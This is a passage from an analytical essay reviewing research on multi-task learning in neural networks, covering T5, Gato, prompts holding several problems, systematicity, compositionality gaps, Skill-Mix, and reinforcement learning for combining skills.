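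These results support the stricter claim, at least for a network of 220 million weights, but how strongly is less clear. The developers could pick a different saved version of the jointly trained network for each task, which favoured joint training. However, each specialist got 262,144 training steps on its own task after the shared first stage, while the joint network had to divide the same total number of steps among all the tasks. Some of the gap may therefore come from less training on each task. When the developers then fine-tuned the joint network for each task, it recovered almost completely, to 83.11 on GLUE, so joint training had done little lasting harm.

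### Gato and Marcus's objection

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning, conversation and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Gato had about 1.2 billion weights. The researchers turned all the data into tokens, including joint angles and button presses, and trained Gato to predict the tokens that stood for text or actions. Image tokens served only as input. They usually began with a recorded demonstration to show Gato which control task to do.

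Gato learned games and simulated robot control mostly by imitating hundreds of specialist agents. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the specialist scores 100, it scored above 50 on more than 450 tasks. That is an impressive number of tasks, but 50 is a fairly low threshold for each one. Gato stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as well as a network trained only for that task.

Gato did less well on Atari, reaching the average human score in 23 games. Reed and colleagues then trained a network of the same design and size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human in 44 out of 51. The gap may come from interference between tasks, as the stricter claim predicts, or from too little training on Atari, which made up only about a fifth of the sequences Gato trained on. As with T5, it is hard to tell which. Gato's average performance rose steadily across the three network sizes they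 tried, which suggests that a larger network might have closed some of the gap. They kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time.

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, declared on Twitter that "The Game is Over!" and that reaching AGI was now a matter of scale. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, he wrote that Gato showed moments of brilliance "coupled with absolute discomprehension", and that success on a few problems doesn't guarantee that the same strategy will solve the rest. In Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, he used the example of a baseball photograph. Gato's first caption correctly described a player pitching a ball, but its second described a man throwing a ball at the pitcher, and its third described a batter and a catcher who weren't in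 the picture. Marcus also noted that Gato rarely did as well as other systems of the time.

Reed and colleagues had themselves called Gato's captions and conversation rudimentary, so the errors were not in dispute. The errors undermine the idea that performing many tasks amounts to understanding, but they are little evidence about whether one network can learn several tasks, because networks with only one job made similar mistakes. Marcus himself paired Gato with DALL-E 2, an image generator that mixed up a red cube on a blue cube with a blue cube on a red one.

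### A current model across unlike fields

More recent results make it much harder to argue that a network with many skills has only half-learned them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, gives a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The same model scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests software work at a command line, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 63.4% on a test of professional health questions. It scored 0.84 out of 1 at reading sheet music for string quartets, compared with 0.19 for OpenAI's previous model.

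OpenAI ran many of these tests itself and reports the best result at any level of effort, so the figures are probably too high. Even if reduced by any reasonable amount, they would still show that Astra can do more than one task. But the announcement compares Astra only with other general models, not with specialists of similar size, so the figures don't settle the stricter claim.

### Coverage and transfer

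A model can become able to do many tasks through coverage, meaning that its training data include examples of many tasks, or through transfer, meaning that training on some tasks improves its performance on others it was not trained on. Either one refutes the learning claim. But general capability requires handling tasks that the builders did not foresee, and only transfer offers much hope of that.

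Transfer and coverage are easy to confuse in language models. GPT-2 wasn't specifically trained to translate, but Radford and colleagues found sentences in its training text that quoted some French and then gave the English, so part of what looked like transfer was accidental coverage. OpenAI says that Astra had "targeted training for professional environments", so its skill with spreadsheets and presentations comes at least partly from deliberate coverage.

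Reed and colleagues tested transfer more directly by removing four tasks from the training data, then fine-tuning a smaller version of Gato on a few demonstrations of each. Training on all the remaining data gave the best results on two of them, balancing a pole and a simulated assembly job. Training on text and images alone did not help with the pole and made the assembly results worse. On the third task, collecting apples in a simulated maze, training on similar mazes was enough, and the other data added no visible benefit. On the fourth, an Atari boxing game, a network that started from random weights did better than any of the pretrained ones.

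Transfer between closely related tasks was much stronger. Gato had been trained to stack red blocks on blue ones, and after 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network that learned the new task from scratch succeeded in one attempt out of 200. *RoboCat* (2023) used a similar method with 240 robot tasks, then added 13 more by fine-tuning, using between 100 and 1,000 human demonstrations for each of the real-world ones. Fine-tuning extends coverage with relatively little data, though the robot still needed the demonstrations.

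T5's developers also left each task out of the mixture in turn and fine-tuned on it afterwards. The resulting networks did nearly as well as those trained on the task from the start, scoring 81.98 on GLUE compared with 83.11. Networks trained only on unlabelled text before fine-tuning did just as well or better, so most of the useful preparation seems to have come from the text rather than from the other tasks.

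For current reasoning models, the more pressing question is how intensive training in one subject affects their other abilities. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, further trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a language model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions, and another learned by reinforcement, with a reward for the correct final answer.

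| Test | Original model | Imitated solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

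Both copies became far better at mathematics and also improved in science and planning. The copy that imitated solutions got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while the reinforcement-learning copy improved at programming and followed instructions about as well as before. This fits the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues, as does Huan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning changed the model's output probabilities less than imitation did. Huan and colleagues saw the same general pattern among more than 20 published models, although those models also differed in many other ways.

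The gains are good evidence that training in one subject can help with others, but weaker evidence of transfer to anything entirely new. The original model had not yet had the usual training in answering requests, so its very low scores on planning and conversation may partly reflect answers in the wrong form. Its first training also presumably included a great deal of code and science, and training on mathematics may have made that knowledge easier to use without adding to it.

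OpenAI faced the problem of coverage when it tested Astra's ability to exploit software flaws. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, some of which its training data might have described. OpenAI therefore built a second benchmark from vulnerabilities found in the previous three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the first benchmark and 5.5% on the second. Familiarity may explain only some of the drop, since the newer set could simply be harder. The second benchmark also used new problems of a kind that Astra already knew, which is a much weaker test of novelty than a new kind of task.

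## What happens when several unrelated tasks are put in one prompt?

A network with many skills could still make mistakes when a user asks for several things at once, as the single-request claim predicts. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) compared models' accuracy per question when each question was asked alone and when several were asked together, using problems the models had already solved.

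### Solved alone, failed together

Li and colleagues tested eight language models on eight datasets, ranging from one-word factual questions to competition mathematics. For each model, they kept only the problems it solved in all three attempts when given one at a time. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these problems in one prompt and graded each answer separately. Because a model can get a problem right three times by luck, they measured its accuracy on single problems in fresh runs.

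Accuracy per problem fell on six of the eight datasets when several problems shared a prompt. It would have stayed the same if the problems did not affect each other. Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when given ten questions at a time. Three small models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 lost the most. The length limit doesn't explain the losses, because fewer than 1% of responses reached it on most datasets.

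The two exceptions were sets of questions that need little reasoning. One asks for facts such as capitals and chemical symbols, and the other asks yes-or-no questions that take a few steps of common sense. Most models did better on the yes-or-no questions when they were given in groups of six, in one case by 6.7 points. Li and colleagues suspect that models overthink such questions when given them one at a time.

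An ordinary user of Opus 5 should expect a loss smaller than 7 points. When Li and colleagues gave it all the GPQA-Diamond questions in random groups of six, its accuracy dropped by 0.9 points, from 89.5% to 88.7% after rounding. These groups were smaller, and the full set includes questions that Opus 5 gets right only some of the time, so its score on them can rise as well as fall. Each prompt drew on a single dataset, so a model might face ten science questions or ten integrals, but never a mix of the two. The experiments therefore tested unrelated problems within one task.

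### How reasoning shrinks

Reasoning models write out their working, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. To see how they divided this working, Li and colleagues labelled the problems Q01, Q02 and so on, and told the models to name the label whenever they turned to a problem. They could then count the tokens spent on each. In the seven models whose reasoning they could read, the count followed a rough power law:

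T(k) / T(1) ≈ kᵐ

The number of reasoning tokens a model uses per problem is modeled as T(k) = T(1) · k^m, where T(1) is the number for a problem given alone, T(k) is the number for each problem in a prompt with k problems, and m is a constant fitted for each model and dataset. The median m was −0.54. At that value, each problem in a ten-problem prompt gets 10^(−0.54) ≈ 0.29 of its usual reasoning, so a problem that normally takes 4,000 tokens gets about 1,150. Ten such problems get about 11,500 tokens in total, which is more than the 4,000 for one problem but less than the 40,000 they would get separately.

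When problems share a prompt, long and short ones lose roughly the same share of their reasoning tokens, yet the long ones fail far more often. Li and colleagues infer that short problems usually get more reasoning than they need. Suppose a long problem takes 4,000 tokens alone and needs at least 3,000, while a short one takes 400 and needs only 50. In a prompt with ten problems, they get about 1,150 and 115 tokens, so only the short one still has enough.

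To check that shorter reasoning could cause the losses, they gave models single problems and cut off the reasoning at the length the same problem had received in a group. Accuracy again fell most on the longest problems. It also fell further than it had in the groups, presumably because a model that is cut off abruptly can't plan a shorter solution. The test shows that too little reasoning is enough to produce this kind of failure, but it doesn't rule out other causes in a shared prompt.

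The shrinkage varies a lot between models. Qwen3.8-27B, the newest of the seven, had a median m of −0.15, so each problem in a prompt of ten gets about 71% of its usual reasoning. On a set of mathematics problems, most models reasoned less about problems near the end of a twenty-problem prompt and got more of them wrong, but Qwen3.8-27B did neither. For Opus 5, Li and colleagues could count only total output, which fell by 18% per question in groups of six. The mechanism probably applies to Opus 5 too, but the evidence is weaker.

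Training also affects how much accuracy a model loses when it reasons less. Li and colleagues compared three successive training stages of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Reasoning shrank at a similar rate in all three, but the final version, which was trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, lost much less accuracy for the same reduction.

### Grouping problems by fragility

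Li and colleagues call a problem fragile if a model tends to fail it when the prompt also contains other problems. For any one model, the same problems tended to be fragile however many were in the prompt, with a correlation of 0.81 after correction for noise. The correlation between models was only 0.24, so fragility depends on the model as well as the problem.

This makes it possible to plan the groups. The researchers measured how much accuracy each problem lost at each group size, then put robust problems into large groups and fragile ones into small groups or prompts of their own. Some of their results on GPQA-Diamond were:

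| Model | Accuracy alone | Random groups of six | Grouped by fragility | Tokens saved by fragility grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5% | 51.8% | 57.9% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83.2% | 79.2% | 84.0% | 5% |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 49.1% | 23.6% | 49.6% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 24% |

Across all models and every dataset except AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, this grouping saved 43% of tokens with no loss of average accuracy. It is a useful way to save money, but it restores accuracy partly by giving the model the hard problems one at a time. On AIME, accuracy fell on nearly every problem even in groups of three, so the method grouped almost none of them.

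Measuring fragility also requires running every problem many times first. A simple predictor that used only the text of a new problem saved 31% of tokens on average and lowered the score by at most half a point on any dataset. For Opus 5, however, it saved almost no tokens and lowered the score by two points.

### When company helps

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *Multi-Task Inference*, Son, Baek and colleagues (2024) built 25 combinations of two or three sub-tasks, such as classifying a passage and then answering a question about it, with 200 examples of each combination. They gave a model the sub-tasks either one by one or all in one prompt, and counted an example as correct only if every part was right.

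GPT-4 scored higher when the tasks were in one prompt than when they were given separately. Its score rose by 6.8 points, from 35.7% to 42.5%, on tasks that didn't depend on each other, and by 17.4 points on tasks that did. The average gain over all combinations was 12.1 points. The reported gain of up to 12.4 points comes from subtracting the average score for separate prompts over all combinations (30.8%) from the one-prompt score on only the dependent tasks (43.2%). Several weaker models did worse with the tasks together.

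Even the independent parts were about related material, and seeing the next part sometimes helped with the current one. Son and colleagues examined 107 examples that GPT-4 got right only when the parts were given together. When given the parts separately, GPT-4 had refused to choose any answer in a quarter of these examples and had given several answers in another 8%. Seeing the later question apparently helped by indicating that one definite answer existed. They found no clear pattern in 58% of the examples. On a separate set made up mostly of translation and summarisation, where seeing one part was little help with another, the advantage disappeared. When the parts were combined, GPT-4's score for overlap with reference texts fell from 0.47 to 0.39 on the first part and from 0.39 to 0.38 on the last.

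The two studies don't really conflict. Son and colleagues used two or three related parts and a model that predates long hidden reasoning, while Li and colleagues used up to twenty unrelated problems and models whose long reasoning could be shortened. When Son and colleagues also tried putting several examples of the same sub-task in one prompt, which is much closer to the later design, GPT-4's score on the independent sub-tasks fell from 35.7% to 31.0%.

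### Hundreds of items

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, tested a much wider range, from 2 to 2,000 items in a prompt. They asked sixteen models for a single total, such as the number of positive film reviews, and used only items that every model had handled correctly when given them one at a time. Success rates fell slightly until prompts reached somewhere between 20 and 100 items, then collapsed. With 2,000 items, every model got the total right less than 20% of the time.

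Their grading is much stricter than Li and colleagues', because one mistake can make the whole answer wrong. A model that classifies 99% of reviews correctly would get all 200 right only about 13% of the time, although a count can still be correct if opposite errors cancel. The collapse therefore doesn't imply that models got most items wrong. When Chen and colleagues also asked some of the models for an answer on each item, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 5.5 wrong items in the runs where it made such errors, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 117. The first figure suggests occasional mistakes, while the second suggests that the model stopped tracking the items or stopped processing them.

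Chen and colleagues found that the number of items mattered more than the length of the prompt. Padding each item with irrelevant sentences more than doubled the average length but hardly changed the results. They also capped each response at 20,000 tokens, or ten tokens per item when there were 2,000 items, so the most extreme failures may partly reflect the cap. Responses seldom included a warning about the problem. Of the 171 runs that left items out, only 27 included a suggestion to work in batches.

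### Many instructions for one answer

A user can also overload a model with instructions about a single piece of writing. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested twenty models by asking for a business report that included up to 500 given words. When given 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. That figure is now out of date, as *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), from the software company Arize, reported a tenfold improvement on a similar test, though this is a vendor's own measurement.

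Long lists of instructions are hard to follow in full largely because each instruction adds another chance of failure. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, measured how often GPT-4o followed each of fifteen instructions given alone. It always wrote a title when asked, but used a particular character the requested number of times in only 62% of cases. Its average success rate was about 90%, so it would follow ten such instructions together in only about a third of its answers, even if they never interfered with each other. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that failures on different instructions are only weakly correlated, which is consistent with mostly independent errors, but also that performance drops sharply as instructions accumulate.

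The tasks also interfere with each other to some extent. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, and checked each replacement separately. The model could follow about 37 rules before its accuracy per replacement fell to 95%, or about half as many when every word needed replacing. Multiplying the success rates of separate tasks can't explain this fall, because it is a fall in accuracy on single replacements. Kutomanov also describes an experiment by Mittal in which a requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on school arithmetic from 93% to 27%.

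### Several tasks in one forward pass

In all these experiments, a model can work through its prompt one piece at a time. A harder question is whether it can work on several tasks at once within a single forward pass (one run through the network's layers to produce probabilities for the next token).

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, found that it can, in a limited sense. They showed models a shuffled list of worked additions, some with the answer in digits and others with the answer in English, French or Spanish, followed by a new sum such as 91 + 83. The prompt didn't specify which form to use. Llama-3 70B gave substantial probability to the correct answer in all four forms, with about 52% on one of them and between 11% and 22% on each of the others. They describe this roughly as

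P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) · P(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over the tasks the examples might illustrate. A mixture like this could simply reflect uncertainty about what the user wants, but the model can't put probability on the right answer to each task without doing at least some of the work for each.

A network can do this without being trained on mixed prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a small network to pick out one character from a string of eight. Each training prompt contained examples of only one position. When they gave the network a prompt with equal numbers of examples for the second and sixth positions, it assigned each answer a probability of about one half. They proved that a seven-layer network of the same general type can combine any number of tasks this way if each layer has enough parallel components. They did not prove that training would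 find the right weights. In one family of models, larger models generally handled more tasks at once.

In practice the model can't give all these answers together, because once the software picks a first token, the model usually continues with the task that token belongs to. Its ability to compute several tasks at once, which Xiong and colleagues call task superposition, is still evidence against a strict limit of one task per forward pass.

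### Inability or misallocation?

Models routinely answer most of the problems in a shared prompt correctly, so the single-request claim is false as a statement about what networks can do. For prompts of up to about twenty problems, the best explanation of the losses is that models misallocate their effort. They still solve problems that need little reasoning but fail long ones, and cutting the reasoning on a single problem produces similar failures. Li and colleagues did not run the most direct test, which would be to make a model spend its usual amount of reasoning on each of ten problems in the same prompt. If accuracy then recovered fully, the losses would be due entirely to how models divide their effort. With hundreds of items or dozens of rules, there is a stronger case for a real limit on what a model can keep track of, but such a limit would apply to many small jobs of one kind as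 much as to a mixture of different tasks.

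## Can a model combine skills that it learned separately?

The problems that Li and colleagues put in one prompt were independent, so a wrong answer to one could not make the next one wrong. When a task combines skills, each step usually depends on the result of an earlier one. A model that can do each step separately may still fail to combine them, as the combination claim predicts.

### Systematicity

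Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) made a more careful version of the claim that neural networks can't combine skills, and it is the best one in philosophy. Their paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compared neural networks, then often called connectionist models, with the symbol-based models traditional in cognitive science. They pointed out that having one ability can mean having another. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. This property is called systematicity.

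People who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John." This is easy to explain if the mind is a symbolic system, which represents the thought as a structure with one slot for the person who loves and another for the person loved. Any name that fits one slot fits the other. A neural network can learn to handle both sentences, but engineers could just as well train one that handles only the first. The neural network's architecture therefore doesn't explain why people always have both abilities.

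*Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the dispute, presents the challenge as a dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, they are not an adequate theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a symbolic system, they are not an alternative to the symbolic theory. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace that theory, but a weak objection to networks as a basis for AI, because a network that had developed something like symbols internally would still combine skills.

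Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the complaint in a 2018 experiment. Their test, SCAN, pairs simple commands with actions, such as "jump twice" with jumping two times. They trained recurrent networks, a standard design for language at the time, on many combinations that used verbs like "walk" and "run", but on "jump" only by itself. A person who understands "walk twice" can understand "jump twice" without being taught it. The networks got almost all such commands wrong, although they did very well on new commands when every verb had appeared in combinations during training.

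In 2023 Lake and Baroni largely overcame this failure by changing the training. They gave a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, many small puzzles with made-up words whose meanings changed in each puzzle. Memorising the meanings didn't help, so the network had to work them out from a few examples and combine them. It did about as well as people on new puzzles of this kind, and similar training solved the "jump" problem almost completely. The network still failed when a command required a longer series of actions than it had practised. So an ordinary network can learn to combine words systematically, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that its architecture doesn't guarantee it.

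### Two-step questions

Language models learn many separate facts, which makes it easy to test whether they can combine two of them. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues asked models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family questions that required two facts about a celebrity, such as "What is the capital of the country where this person was born?" They also asked for each fact separately. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, out of those for which it gets both facts right. If a model gets both facts right for 500 questions but answers only 300 of the combined questions correctly, the gap is 40%.

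The gap was about 40% and did not shrink with model size. Larger models recalled more facts but were no better at combining them.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that the gap persisted in newer models, including some from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. The tasks included naming the capital of the country that contains a park, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, and translating a word's opposite into Spanish. The prompts were pairs of inputs and outputs, so the models had to answer without writing down the intermediate result.

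These results show that models are unreliable at combining what they learned separately when they don't write out the steps. The models also got many two-step questions right, so the results don't rule out combination without written steps. But some of those correct answers may not have required combination, since a model might have read the final fact directly.

### Multiplication and logic puzzles

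Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in more detail in *Faith and Fate* that language models only appear to combine steps. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a row to get the highest sum without taking two neighbours. All three kinds of problem break down into small steps, so the researchers could make them harder by adding steps. Accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

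Lack of practice was one possible reason, so they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems of limited size. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Including the full working in the training data didn't help with those.

Dziri and colleagues argued that the models were matching familiar patterns. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. A number ending in 7 times a number ending in 9 always gives a number ending in 3, so a model can get that digit right without multiplying the rest. They also checked how often whole chains of steps from the test problems had appeared in the training data. Chains that had appeared there were more common in the problems that the model solved.

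When the fine-tuned model correctly answered a four-digit by two-digit multiplication, a size it hadn't trained on, its written working contained at least one error 82.3% of the time. In those cases, it can't have reached the answer by following a correct procedure from start to finish. The evidence about familiar chains is weaker because it is correlational, but together these findings make a good case that GPT-3 had not learned general multiplication.

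They also gave a mathematical reason to expect failure on long problems. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, and c the chance that a wrong intermediate result becomes right again at the next step. In a simple version of their argument, the chance sₙ of being right after n steps is

sₙ = (1 − ε − c) · sₙ₋₁ + c

If ε is 1% and c is zero, a model is right after 100 steps about 37% of the time. Over many steps, sₙ approaches c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is very small, because a wrong number rarely leads to the right answer by luck.

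That is a fair assumption for a model that never checks its earlier work, but a reasoning model can check and correct it. If checking raised c to 9% and ε stayed at 1%, the chance of being right would never fall below 90%, however long the problem. Under the same formula, therefore, accuracy can collapse for one model and stay fairly stable for another, depending on how well each finds its mistakes.

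Later models did much better. On ZebraLogic, a 2025 set of the same kind of house puzzle, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved most of the puzzles, though it had much more trouble with the largest ones. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, solved only about a third. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on research-level mathematics is further evidence that models can now manage long chains of dependent steps. Dziri and colleagues' explanation may well be right for the models of 2023, but it was premature to treat those models' failures as a limit of the architecture.

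### Why writing out the steps helps

Suppose a model must use a single forward pass to name the capital of the country that contains the Serengeti. Some layer must retrieve "Tanzania", and a later layer must use it to retrieve "Dodoma". If "Tanzania" only emerges near the end, the layers that could have looked up its capital have already run. The model may have learned the capital, but probably from text that contained the word "Tanzania", which was therefore available to the first layers.

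If the model writes "Tanzania" first, the word becomes part of the input for the next pass, and the model then only has to answer a question about one fact. Similarly, a network with 60 layers that needed 15 for each step of a calculation could do at most four steps in one pass. If it writes down each result, it can use all its layers again for the next step, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps.

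The compositionality gap in one-word answers is therefore weak evidence about a model that can write out its reasoning. But the model still has to learn in training to use written steps properly, as GPT-3's failures on larger multiplications show.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for those failures. They trained language models to carry out series of operations on data structures, which are the ways programs organize data. In a simple problem, the model might have to start with the list [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and then insert 5 at position 1. Positions start at zero, so the answer is [2, 5, 4, 3]. Models that learned by imitating worked solutions did well on problems of familiar length and much worse on longer ones. Models trained with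 reinforcement learning generalized better to the longer problems. GPT-3 had learned multiplication by imitation, so its training method may explain part of its failure.

### Has the model seen the combination before?

A sceptic might still say that a model succeeds only because it has seen the whole combination before. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, have a counting argument against this. The number of ways to choose five skills from a list of 1,000 is

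1,000! / (5! × 995!) ≈ 8.25 trillion

Training data can't contain an example of every combination of skills. If a model can handle even a tenth of the combinations, it must be able to handle some that were not in its training data.

They also argue that as models grow, their ability to combine skills should improve almost as fast as the individual skills. They assume that each piece of text draws on a random set of skills, which is a large simplification because people choose skills to suit what they are writing.

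*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a test. It uses a list of 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. The test picks k skills and a topic at random, and the model must write a sensible text on that topic that uses all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. The limit stops the model from giving each skill its own sentence. The researchers tried some four-skill problems themselves and took over seven minutes on each.

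GPT-4 got full marks on 94% of combinations of two skills, 36% of combinations of five and 29% of combinations of six. A stricter version of the test left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit when the text mentioned a skill by name. On this version, GPT-4's scores fell to 12% for five skills and 8% for six, and GPT-3.5's score fell to zero at four.

The 8 trillion figure doesn't apply directly to this test. With 84 skills left and 100 topics, there are only about 3 billion combinations of five skills and a topic. Yu and colleagues put the number of sentences in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, at up to 50 billion. Their argument therefore depends on how rare the skills and topics are. They estimate the average number of times that a given combination appears as at most

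pₛᵏ · pₜ · L

where pₛ is the average frequency of a skill (at most 0.0144), pₜ is the average frequency of a topic (at most 0.0022) and L is the number of sentences. This is about 0.07 for five skills and 0.001 for six. So at most about 7% of the five-skill combinations should appear in the text. As GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, at least two-fifths of its successes should be new. For six skills, nearly all of them should be.

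Multiplying the frequencies assumes that the skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. The estimate also uses RedPajama as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published. The result for five skills depends heavily on these assumptions, because the training data could account for every success if the combinations were twice as common as estimated. For six skills, they would have to be about 80 times as common.

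But the six-skill result comes from at most 100 combinations, so a score of 8% means at most eight successes. GPT-4 also had three attempts at each combination and graded its own work. The researchers spot-checked the grades, and human graders' scores differed from each other more than their average differed from GPT-4's scores, so the grading was reasonable but not precise.

Skill-Mix is good evidence that GPT-4 could combine familiar skills in new ways. It is weaker evidence about tasks in which one step depends on the result of another, because a paragraph can contain both a metaphor and a red herring without either depending on the other.

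### Can reinforcement learning teach new combinations?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use old ones more reliably. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 5% to 90%. With 64 attempts, the original model would solve it at least once about 96% of the time, so the difference between the two models almost disappears. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites work by Yue and colleagues that found this pattern in real models. This suggests that training mostly made the models more reliable at what they could already do.

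Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, directly tested whether a model can combine skills it learned separately. They invented functions that change a string of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught a model each function separately. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to solve combinations it hadn't trained on, including some with more than two functions. Ordinary next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect.

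The skill also helped with Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. The model had learned the basic skills for Countdown but had no training in combining them for that task. This is the most encouraging result for general capability, because the model seems to have learned something about combining skills that carries over from one task to another.

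Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. To learn that, it also needed to train on at least some problems that combined functions. They also argue that pass@k comparisons are misleading when the original model can already do the task. According to a blog summary of the study, also titled *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, the trained model kept its advantage over the original on problems with three or more functions, even when both had many attempts.

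Yuan and colleagues' problems looked like computer code, with one function call inside another. Language models are trained on a lot of such code, so nesting functions was probably familiar to the model. Applying it to these invented functions was new, but the experiment doesn't show a model learning to combine skills from scratch.

*Select and Improve* (2026) got a different result with chains of arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning made the model better at chains of three to five parts if its supervised training had included some two-part chains, but not if that training had covered only the separate skills.

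Qu's experiment helps to explain the disagreement. He taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings until they did each one almost perfectly. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, going back to zero after nine. Applying them in that order to 52841 gives 28415 and then 58415. Qu then gave the models 150 new problems that required two to four operations, and no model solved any of them in 64 attempts at each.

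The table shows the average success rate per attempt before and after reinforcement learning. The columns differ in how many worked examples of combined skills the models had seen beforehand.

| Model | No examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

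Without examples, the two Qwen models learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because none of their attempts succeeded. When every attempt gets a reward of zero, training can't favor one over another. Gemma had also solved none of the 150 test problems, but it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

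This probably also explains why Yuan and colleagues succeeded where *Select and Improve* did not. Reinforcement learning can build on a combination of skills only if the model occasionally gets it right by itself.

It also means that whether an ability is new is partly a matter of degree. A solution with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on each attempt would appear in fewer than 1% of sets of 64 attempts. If training makes that solution reliable, researchers could disagree about whether the model gained a new ability or sharpened an existing one, but the change would be large for anyone who wants to use the model.

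Qu also tested models that had learned the first operation separately but had seen the second only in combinations. With 300 examples, they learned to solve some of the combined problems but still almost always failed at the second operation by itself. Testing skills separately can therefore miss a skill that a model can use in combination with others.

### Training on combined tasks

He and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. They trained one copy of a model on single operations and another on series of operations, for the same number of steps. Training on single operations helped only a little with longer series of the same operation, and hardly at all with series that mixed insertions and deletions. The copy trained on series improved at series and did about as well on single operations as the first copy.

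The difference was greatest when a problem split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. The copy trained on single operations performed them nearly perfectly, but its accuracy on combined problems soon fell almost to zero as they got longer. The copy trained on combined problems did considerably better on them, though it also got much worse as length increased. A small follow-up with realistic tool-calling tasks gave preliminary signs of the same asymmetry.

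In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored above 69% on separate skills after reinforcement learning, but almost always failed to generalise to problems that needed two skills together. Training on combinations seems to work better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that the answer to the first becomes part of the second. On chains of three problems, a model with four billion weights scored 69.4% after training on these pairs, compared with 40.3% after training on ordinary problems, and one with 30 billion scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%.

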